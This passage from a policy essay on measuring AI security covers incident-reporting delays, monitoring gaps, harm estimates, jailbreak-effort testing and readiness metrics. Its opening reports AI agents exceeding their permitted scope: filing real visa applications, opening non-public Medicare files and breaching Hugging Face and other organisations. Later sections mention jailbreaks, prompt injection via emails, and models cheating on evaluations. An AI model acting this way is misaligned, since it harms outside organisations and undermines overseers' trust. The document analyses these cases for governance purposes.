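The share of incidents detected depends on how long people have been looking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that took months to become public. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

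On 18 June of the same year, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the government heard on 10 September. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune, a group of OpenAI's agents probably also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, on 11 to 13 July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

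| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | First known disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 5 days from the start |
| Three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October | October, by Anthropic | At least 123 days for those in May |

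The incident at Hugging Face was disclosed by far the fastest, and it was the only one the victim announced itself. The announcement came four days before OpenAI had connected the attack with its agents. Four cases are too few for a general rule, but the difference makes sense because Hugging Face is a technology company with engineers who watch its systems. An office that receives 20 incomplete forms has much less reason to suspect anything, because people abandon forms all the time. In the visa case, the government learned what had happened because Anthropic reported it, and without that report no database would have listed the incident.

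The 84 days in the Medicare case combine two delays. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of the event, depending on when in August it found out, and the government heard 10 to 40 days after that. Faster reporting could have removed only the second delay, and the first depends on whether anyone was checking what the agent had done.

Delays in disclosure distort yearly counts of incidents, as they do counts of research papers. Suppose that 100 incidents occur evenly through each year and that every one becomes public after 84 days. A count of that year's incidents on 31 December would include about 77, because those since early October would still be unknown. If the delay fell to 30 days the following year, the count on the same date would be about 92. That is a 19% rise, even though only the speed of disclosure changed. Agencies can avoid this by waiting a fixed number of months after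 each year ends before counting its incidents.

CISA's cybersecurity plan treats shorter times to detection as a sign of success, but the average time can rise when detection improves. For example, a company might find ten incidents one year, each after 10 days. The next year it finds ten more just as quickly, then searches its old logs and finds another five that had gone unnoticed for 200 days. Its average time to detection rises from 10 days to 73. The company is now better informed, but its average would have been lower if it had left the logs alone. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, would still be 10 days. A published list of the dates would be better than either figure.

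### Missing monitoring and evidence

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop where more than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed how organisations handle AI incidents. It covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST announced the resulting report on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

Participants thought organisations would miss many of these incidents with their current tools. According to ExecutiveGov, ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may not reveal hidden instructions that redirect a model, a change in how a model behaves, or an agent exceeding its permissions. In the usual logs, an agent that reads confidential files with a valid account looks like an employee at work. One proposal was to record agents' reasoning and planning steps. If companies adopt it, the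 number of detected incidents will rise for several years, but very little of that rise will mean that security is getting worse.

Even after someone notices an incident, investigators who repeat the agent's task may not see the behaviour again, because a model can respond differently to the same input. That makes it harder to establish whether an attacker caused the behaviour, which is what separates a cyberattack from a control incident. Some incidents will be put in the wrong category, and a few perhaps in neither.

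The records needed to establish what happened may belong to another company. A hospital might buy a chatbot from a reseller, who runs it on a cloud provider's machines using a fourth firm's model. Each has part of the evidence, and the hospital may have no right to see what the others hold. Participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, duties to preserve evidence and requirements that suppliers notify customers of incidents. Without such clauses, the share of detected incidents that are reported can be low even when everyone is honest, because the firm that detects the problem is not the one harmed by it.

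MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's warning that traditional procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, possibly with one part on cyberattacks involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction. It will also look at what organisations should log and how they should share it. Earlier in the year, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems after release, including how to track incidents.

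GAO found similar gaps among defenders. Several of its experts named insufficient data sharing as a main obstacle, and better sharing of threat information is one of GAO's 16 policy options. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence. Without agreed criteria, an organisation will struggle to determine how much an AI tool contributed to a break-in.

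### What would mandatory reporting change?

In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) wrote that most jurisdictions had no legal duty to report AI incidents and no standard way of classifying them. Soon after the visa case, Hoefer reports, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. On 15 October it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting to federal officials. A day later NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices, which include notifying affected parties, the government and the public.

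Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority, from sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Only reporting is much use for counting incidents. If five companies warn one another about the same flaw, there may be five messages about one problem. The duplication is fine for anyone trying to fix the flaw, but it makes the number of messages a very unreliable measure of the number of incidents.

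A reporting duty mainly affects the share of detected incidents that companies report. In the second year of the earlier example, 80 incidents occurred, and companies detected 40 and reported 20. A law that made them report everything they detected would raise the count to 40, again with no change in the number of incidents. The first figures under a new law are therefore a baseline for later years, and a government that compares them with the previous year's voluntary reports could mistake an increase in reporting for an increase in incidents.

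A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If they responded to the law by cutting their monitoring, and the share of incidents they detected fell from 50% to 25%, they would detect 20 incidents and report all 20. Every company would be complying and the count would be the same as before the law, but companies would know about half as many of the incidents they could fix. Comparisons between companies are also less reliable, because the firms that look hardest tend to report most, as in the OECD's survey data. A regulator that punished companies for each report could therefore punish the careful ones.

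A reporting rule needs a monitoring rule beside it, and some way to check that the monitoring works. Under the practices published in October, developers should watch for unexpected activity and test their monitors. An inspector could go further by comparing a random sample of an agent's logs with what the company reported.

Since 2021, American rules have required manufacturers and operators of automated cars to report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency. In Stanford HAI's figures, monthly reports rose from roughly 10 to 25 in the early years to more than 80 in many months of late 2024 and 2025. Waymo, which runs by far the largest service, accounts for most of them. A crash leaves damage and usually a witness, so the share detected was probably high from the start, and growth in automated traffic is the obvious explanation for much of the rise.

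The crash reports are much more informative when the distance driven is also known. Waymo compared its crashes with those that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. It had 8 crashes between vehicles at intersections in which someone reported an injury, compared with an expected 198 for human drivers. Stanford HAI advises readers to keep in mind that these are the company's own calculations, but outsiders can at least dispute them because the distance is known. A rule for AI agents could likewise require developers to state how many hours their agents ran. If reported incidents then rose from 20 in one million hours to 40 in four million, the incident rate would have halved, provided that detection had stayed the same.

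Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure only for severe incidents, and a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST modelled on the one to which American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes. Severe incidents are harder to hide, so a count of them should depend less on how hard people are looking, though there may be too few to show a trend. An anonymous database could collect many more small failures, which are useful to engineers, but the number of reports would mostly depend on how much people trusted the database.

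In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey proposed a bill to create a five-member board that would examine major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, more along the lines of an air crash investigation. The board would have no power to regulate. It would handle only a few cases a year and would not help count the rest. It could establish when each incident it examined began, who noticed it and why nobody noticed sooner. An official needs at least some of those answers to judge whether an increase in reports is good or bad news.

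## Which measures come closer to security itself?

Four other measures are closer to what a government wants to know: the harm attacks cause, the effort an expert needs to defeat a safeguard, how well prepared a country is, and whether outsiders can confirm what AI developers claim. Each takes more work than counting papers or incidents. They also measure different things, so a country could improve on one while getting worse on another.

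| Measure | What it observes | Who supplies the data | How soon it responds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Money lost, services interrupted, people hurt, information stolen | Victims, insurers, police | Months or years after an attack | Victims miss or hide losses; one huge incident can swamp the total |
| Expert effort | The time skilled testers need to get past a safeguard | Testers, if the developer gives them access | Within weeks of a new model | Better testers make the same safeguard look weaker |
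| National readiness | Laws, plans, skills and habits | Officials, companies and universities | When somebody repeats the assessment | Plans can improve while systems stay the same |
| Independent verification | Whether a developer's claim survives an outside check | Evaluators, if the developer gives them access | Weeks or months per claim | Developers may choose which claims to open up |

### Counting harm instead of flaws

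In *Counting the Costs*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, Scott (2025) argued that governments should judge cybersecurity mainly by the harm that incidents cause. He was writing about cybersecurity in general, but the argument fits both senses of AI security. A company can lose money when someone manipulates its chatbot or clones its director's voice.

Scott separates harms from what he calls attributes, such as the number of flaws in software or the share of firms that use a safeguard. Adoption is only an attribute in his scheme, though Lane called it an outcome in her chain from inputs to goals. He wants governments to keep collecting attributes, but he doubts that anyone can interpret them without knowing what harm followed.

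His best example comes from Microsoft. In 2015, about half of the memory-safety flaws it patched were of a type called use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. By 2022 the share was 15%. Over the same period, almost every other type of memory-safety flaw became more common. Attackers may have lost a favourite way into Microsoft's software, switched easily to another, or never used these flaws much. We can't tell which from the number of flaws, and a count of the ways people have found to manipulate a chatbot would be just as ambiguous.

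Measuring harm can also expose advice that backfires. NIST once recommended complicated passwords and frequent changes. Adoption figures would have made this advice look successful, but many people responded by rotating between similar passwords or adding "123!" to the end, and attackers learned to guess these patterns.

### What do attacks cost?

Scott collected estimates of the losses from cyber incidents in 2022, and they vary widely. The International Monetary Fund put reported losses at around $5 billion, while the FBI put American losses alone at $10.3 billion. Other estimates ranged from $42.8 billion to $8.4 trillion. The highest, quoted by a White House adviser, is nearly 1,700 times the IMF's. Only the IMF and the FBI seem to have relied entirely on confirmed incidents. The sources also define cyber incidents differently, so a government that changed its source between two years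 would learn nothing from comparing the figures.

Such totals become less reliable as people repeat them. Researchers who estimated the cost of cybercrime in 2012 scaled British figures up to the whole world and warned readers not to add the columns together. Journalists added them anyway, and the largest item in their headline total was British income tax evasion, multiplied by about twenty.

Victims could supply better data, but few do. Publicly traded American companies must report cyber incidents that matter to investors, but of the nearly 200 incident reports that Scott could consult, only seven estimated the cost. Part of the reason is that victims report early. Under the proposed rules for operators of critical infrastructure, the first report would be due within 72 hours, when a victim may still be working out what happened. Scott therefore recommends that victims update each report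 at least once with a revised estimate and explain how they reached it. He also wants one federal office to collect the estimates and publish the totals, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for prices.

Even victims who are willing to report harm cannot report what they have not noticed. Thieves usually copy information, so nothing appears to be missing. In the SolarWinds affair, spies hid malicious code in software updates from March 2020, and their victims found out in December. A harm indicator would have shown almost nothing for most of that year. Theft of an AI model would be similarly hard to notice, because the developer would still have its own copy. The value of the stolen copy would depend on what the thief did with it.

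Other costs fall on people who are not the direct victims. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in 2024, an insurance firm estimated that airlines had lost $860 million. Delta Air Lines alone reported losses of at least $500 million, so either Delta lost far more than its competitors or the estimate was too low. No attacker was involved, so a ministry would also have to decide whether to count the loss in a measure of security.

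Suppose a country can measure its losses well, and they rise from £100 million to £120 million. If the number of internet users grew by 10%, the loss per user rose by about 9%. If the value of online payments grew by 40%, the loss per pound spent fell by about 14%. Scott suggests choosing the denominator to suit the harm, such as population for fraud against individuals and the size of the economy for ransoms that businesses pay.

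A quiet year is also weak evidence that a country has become safer, since most of the cost of security incidents may come from events that happen less than once a year. One list that Scott examined has 25 incidents that each cost at least $800 million and together cost about $370 billion, an average of $14.8 billion. It leaves out SolarWinds, for which one analysis put the cost of the response alone at $100 billion. Adding that would raise the total by 27%.

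Criminals can use AI for crimes they would have committed anyway, so losses from AI crime can rise while total losses stay the same. For example, if fraud costs a country £100 million every year, and the part involving AI grows from £10 million to £30 million, the loss from "AI crime" triples but the public loses no more than before. Officials who want to know whether people are losing more need the total for all fraud, as well as the AI share.

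Harm works best as an indicator of common crimes where victims notice the crime and can estimate their losses, such as fraud with cloned voices. It works badly for model theft or espionage, which may worry governments most.

### How long does an expert need?

Testers can measure how strong a safeguard is before anyone suffers harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its tests include attempts to get past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Such a jailbreak is an attack on an AI system and can also be the first step in an attack that uses one, so the results are relevant to both senses of AI security.

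The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other for certain categories of malicious request. Safeguards varied in strength between models, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

Ministers and journalists described the result more broadly than the institute had. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, increased from minutes to several hours between model generations, "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That sentence omits the limit to certain categories of request. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* says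 the increase happened across "multiple model generations", which suggests a steady trend, although the institute had compared two models.

An attack can still be quick after a 40-fold increase in the time it takes. If jailbreaking the weaker model took ten minutes, jailbreaking the stronger one took 6 hours and 40 minutes, less than one working day. At £100 an hour, the cost would have risen from about £17 to £667, which might deter a casual attacker but would matter little to a criminal gang. If the person who found the jailbreak shared it with 1,000 people, the time spent finding it would come to 24 seconds per user.

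The UK AI Security Institute does not appear to have published a newer figure for expert effort by late November 2026. In February it announced an automated technique that defeats even the best-defended systems. Once software does much of the work, expert hours alone no longer measure the resources an attack takes, and testers also have to report computing time.

The time it takes testers to jailbreak a model depends on their skill as well as on its safeguards, and their skill improves with practice. Suppose that a team took five hours to jailbreak a model last year and takes four hours to jailbreak its successor this year. If the same team now needs only two hours for the old model, the successor takes twice as long to jailbreak, even though comparing this year's four hours with last year's five would suggest that the safeguards had become weaker. The team has to retest the old model to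 find this out.

The time limit for testers also matters, because some of them will fail. Suppose five experts each have 40 hours to break a model. Three break the first model, after two, four and six hours, and two fail. Only two break the next model, after two and four hours. The average time among those who succeeded falls from four hours to three, although the second model is harder to break. The median for all five experts correctly rises, from six hours to more than 40.

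Access can bias the figure in either direction. Testers who know how a safeguard works, or who can send thousands of requests without losing their account, may succeed faster than a criminal would. A short test limited to a few kinds of request may miss a weakness that a patient criminal would find. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a developer with poor safeguards could decline to take part, and the published results would then describe the more careful companies.

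For a country as a whole, the least secure capable model matters most. If one model takes seven hours to jailbreak and another takes ten minutes, a criminal who finds both equally useful will choose the second. The average, about three and a half hours, therefore overstates how well people are protected. Models that anyone can download make this worse, because users can change them in private. In late 2025 such models were four to eight months behind the best commercial ones, according to outside data that the institute cites.

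The measure still has advantages over harm, because it is available soon after a model appears and the people who produce it also find faults that developers can fix. The UK AI Security Institute says that the tests it ran with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

### How ready is a country?

Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) assesses whole countries. *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (GCSCC, 2026) sets out 59 indicators in ten areas. The centre developed them over two years, working with more than 200 experts and running trials in three countries.

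| Area | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | 8 | The government has identified the risks of adopting AI |
| Incident prevention, detection and response | 5 | Crisis plans take account of AI |
| Legislation and law enforcement | 6 | Victims have an effective way to report crimes that involve AI |
| Regulation | 5 | Regulators have the skills to oversee AI security |
| Standards and marketplace | 7 | Organisations can buy insurance against AI attacks |
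| Organisational practices | 8 | Organisations check the security of the AI they buy |
| Awareness and behaviour | 8 | The public follows safe practices |
| Trust in digital services | 3 | Internet users trust online services that use AI |
| Education and training | 6 | Enough people take courses to meet demand for skilled staff |
| Defence and intelligence | 3 | Civil and defence bodies work together formally |

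Despite its name, the metric has no points, levels or weights, and GCSCC sets no pass mark. Its indicators are statements about a country. Assessors hold structured discussions with officials, companies and universities, then write a report with recommendations. A ministry that wanted a number could count the true statements, but that would weight them all equally. A country that met every indicator except the five on incidents would score 54 out of 59, or 92%, with no working plan for responding to an attack.

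Many of the statements would also be hard to mark true or false. "AI users in the general population are aware of AI-related cybersecurity risks" could describe a country where 30% of users know a little or one where 90% know a lot. Twelve of the 59 statements contain some form of the word "consider", and a government could satisfy at least five of those just by thinking about the subject. None of the 59 concerns the number of attacks that succeed or what they cost.

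The metric is better at finding gaps. GCSCC separates the threat from attackers who use AI, the risks of adopting AI systems, and the use of AI for defence, distinctions that CISA's roadmap blurred. If a government discovers that its police cannot record crimes involving AI, it can fix that, which would improve its data on harm.

GCSCC first tried the metric in Mongolia in February 2025. GCSCC's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments* draws on testimonials collected over the following 12 months. According to these, the trial made AI a higher priority, and discussion moved from whether to introduce AI to harder questions, such as the risk of relying on foreign services. The government declared 2026 the "Year of Big Data and AI" and began work on a national AI strategy, which seemed likely to cover cybersecurity. A new AI Academy offered training, and Britain and Japan,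 which had paid for the trial, built closer relations with Mongolian officials.

GCSCC claims only these changes in attention and plans, and it expects tangible effects to take time. It is also hard to know how much of this the trial caused, since the centre was reviewing its own work and most governments became more interested in AI during those months. The assessors ran the trial at an event where they also presented the country's first general cybersecurity review, so even participants might have struggled to say which of the two changed officials' minds.

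### Can outsiders check what developers claim?

Information about the most advanced models comes largely from the companies that build them. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. In written answers, respondents shared a concern that the government could not test or verify AI systems on its own. One complained of "no independent capacity for evaluation". Others feared that agencies without technical staff would have to trust the companies selling to them, and that those companies would then shape policy in their own interest.

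Geller (2026) reported on the survey under the headline *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say*. The evidence is slightly weaker than the headline, because the written questions were optional and the survey's summary gives no percentage for this view. When respondents chose the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% picked speed of response, 48% picked laws and regulations, and 38% picked coordination between government and companies.

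The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already worried about AI were probably more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, supported the survey. But 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government, half of them for ten years or more. Their answers are good evidence of what their agencies lack, though not of how common the problem is.

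Governments can do some testing themselves. IARPA and NIST tested detectors of sabotaged models for years, and the British institute tests models before or shortly after companies release them to the public. An agency mostly needs skilled staff and a right to inspect systems it doesn't own. Without that right, it can verify only what companies let it see.

What a check measures matters as well. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of American experts, has a separate chapter on measuring risk and capability, which are easy to confuse. A capability is something a model can do in a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that by late 2025 models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. The risk to a hospital also depends on whether criminals can get such a model and want to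 attack hospitals, and whether the hospital has repaired the flaws that the model would exploit. A test of a model's hacking ability therefore doesn't measure the danger to any particular target, especially as the hospital's own engineers could use the model to find the flaws first.

Tests of models can also mislead. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. A score overstates what a model could do in a real network if the model reached the answer by a shortcut that would not exist there.

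Suppose a government lists 100 security claims by AI developers and picks 25 at random. Evaluators confirm 16, disprove four and cannot check five because the developers refuse access. They have confirmed 80% of the claims they checked, but the share of all 25 claims that are true could be anywhere from 64% to 84%, depending on the five unchecked ones. If the developers had chosen the 25 claims themselves, the confirmation rate would probably have been close to 100%.

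### The case against a security score

Some security specialists think it is a mistake to look for a better number. *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, cannot measure security. It comes from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group that software security expert Gary McGraw helped to found. Models can learn a benchmark's questions once they are published, and benchmarks usually measure narrow performance. The institute cites research at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that an AI agent could get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing a single task.

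Better tests would not fully solve the problem, because security depends on the whole system, not just the model. For example, a chatbot might ignore 99% of the malicious instructions hidden in emails. If it can make payments by itself and an attacker sends it 500 such emails, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%, assuming the attempts are independent. If a person has to approve every payment, the same chatbot, with the same score, may be safe enough.

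*On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026), a post by a well-known security writer, recommends the institute's work and reproduces its summary. According to the summary, software engineers faced the same problem over the past 30 years. They began by attacking finished programs, then examined the code and design, and eventually judged how companies build software. One result was the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which describes the security work that firms actually do so that others can compare their own. The institute thinks a similar approach will probably work for AI. Until then, it recommends identifying and applying good assurance processes, though it still does not expect a security meter.

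The argument against a single score is convincing, and no average could handle the example of the two offices. The case for judging practice is weaker. McGraw helped create BSIMM, so he could be expected to see promise in the method. Businesses that handle payment cards have also held valid certificates while serious flaws remained. Scott would add that a practice that stops attackers one year may do little the next.

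Still, Scott's harm data will arrive late and miss most quiet thefts, but a developer has to decide today who may copy its model. For rare or hidden attacks, a competent engineer's judgement of how a company works may be the best evidence. For fraud, which happens daily and costs measurable sums, losses are better evidence. After a few years, records of harm can also show which practices reviewers were right to approve.

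### A sample set of indicators

Imagine a country of ten million people with a small AI security team and no major AI developer. It cannot force foreign companies to open their systems, but it buys AI for its hospitals and tax office and can make access for evaluators a condition of those contracts. Its government might publish six indicators.

| Indicator | Sense of AI security | Misreading it guards against |
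|---|---|---|
| 1. Losses from fraud and break-ins per £1,000 of online payments, with the part known to involve AI shown separately | Attacks made with AI | Taking criminals' switch to AI tools for a rise in crime |
| 2. Share of reported incidents for which the victim later gave a final cost | Both | Taking fuller reports for greater harm |
| 3. Median hours that experts need to defeat the safeguards of the weakest widely used model, with last year's model retested | Both | Taking one strong model for a safe market, or better testers for weaker safeguards |
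| 4. Share of secretly planted attacks that public bodies stop, with false alarms per week | Both | Taking the share of known attacks that a supplier detects for the share of all attacks |
| 5. Suppliers' security claims, picked at random, that evaluators confirm, disprove or cannot check | Protecting AI systems | Taking a claim that nobody could check for a true one |
| 6. Share of AI systems, inspected at random, whose owners fixed known flaws within 30 days | Protecting AI systems | Taking a pledge or certificate for a change in the system |

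The Oxford assessment would be useful every few years for finding what the government is missing, but it changes too slowly and its scale is too vague for a yearly figure. The government could also use the British institute's results for the third indicator, as long as the institute tested the models that the country's own citizens use.

The indicators need to be read together, because recorded losses can rise while total losses fall. Suppose recorded losses rise from £200 million to £230 million in a year, while the share of victims who give a final cost doubles from 30% to 60%. If the victims who gave a cost were typical, total losses were about £667 million in the first year and £383 million in the second, a fall of more than 40%. If the victims with the largest losses were the first to give a cost, the fall was smaller, and telephoning a few of the victims who gave none would help to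 establish by how much.
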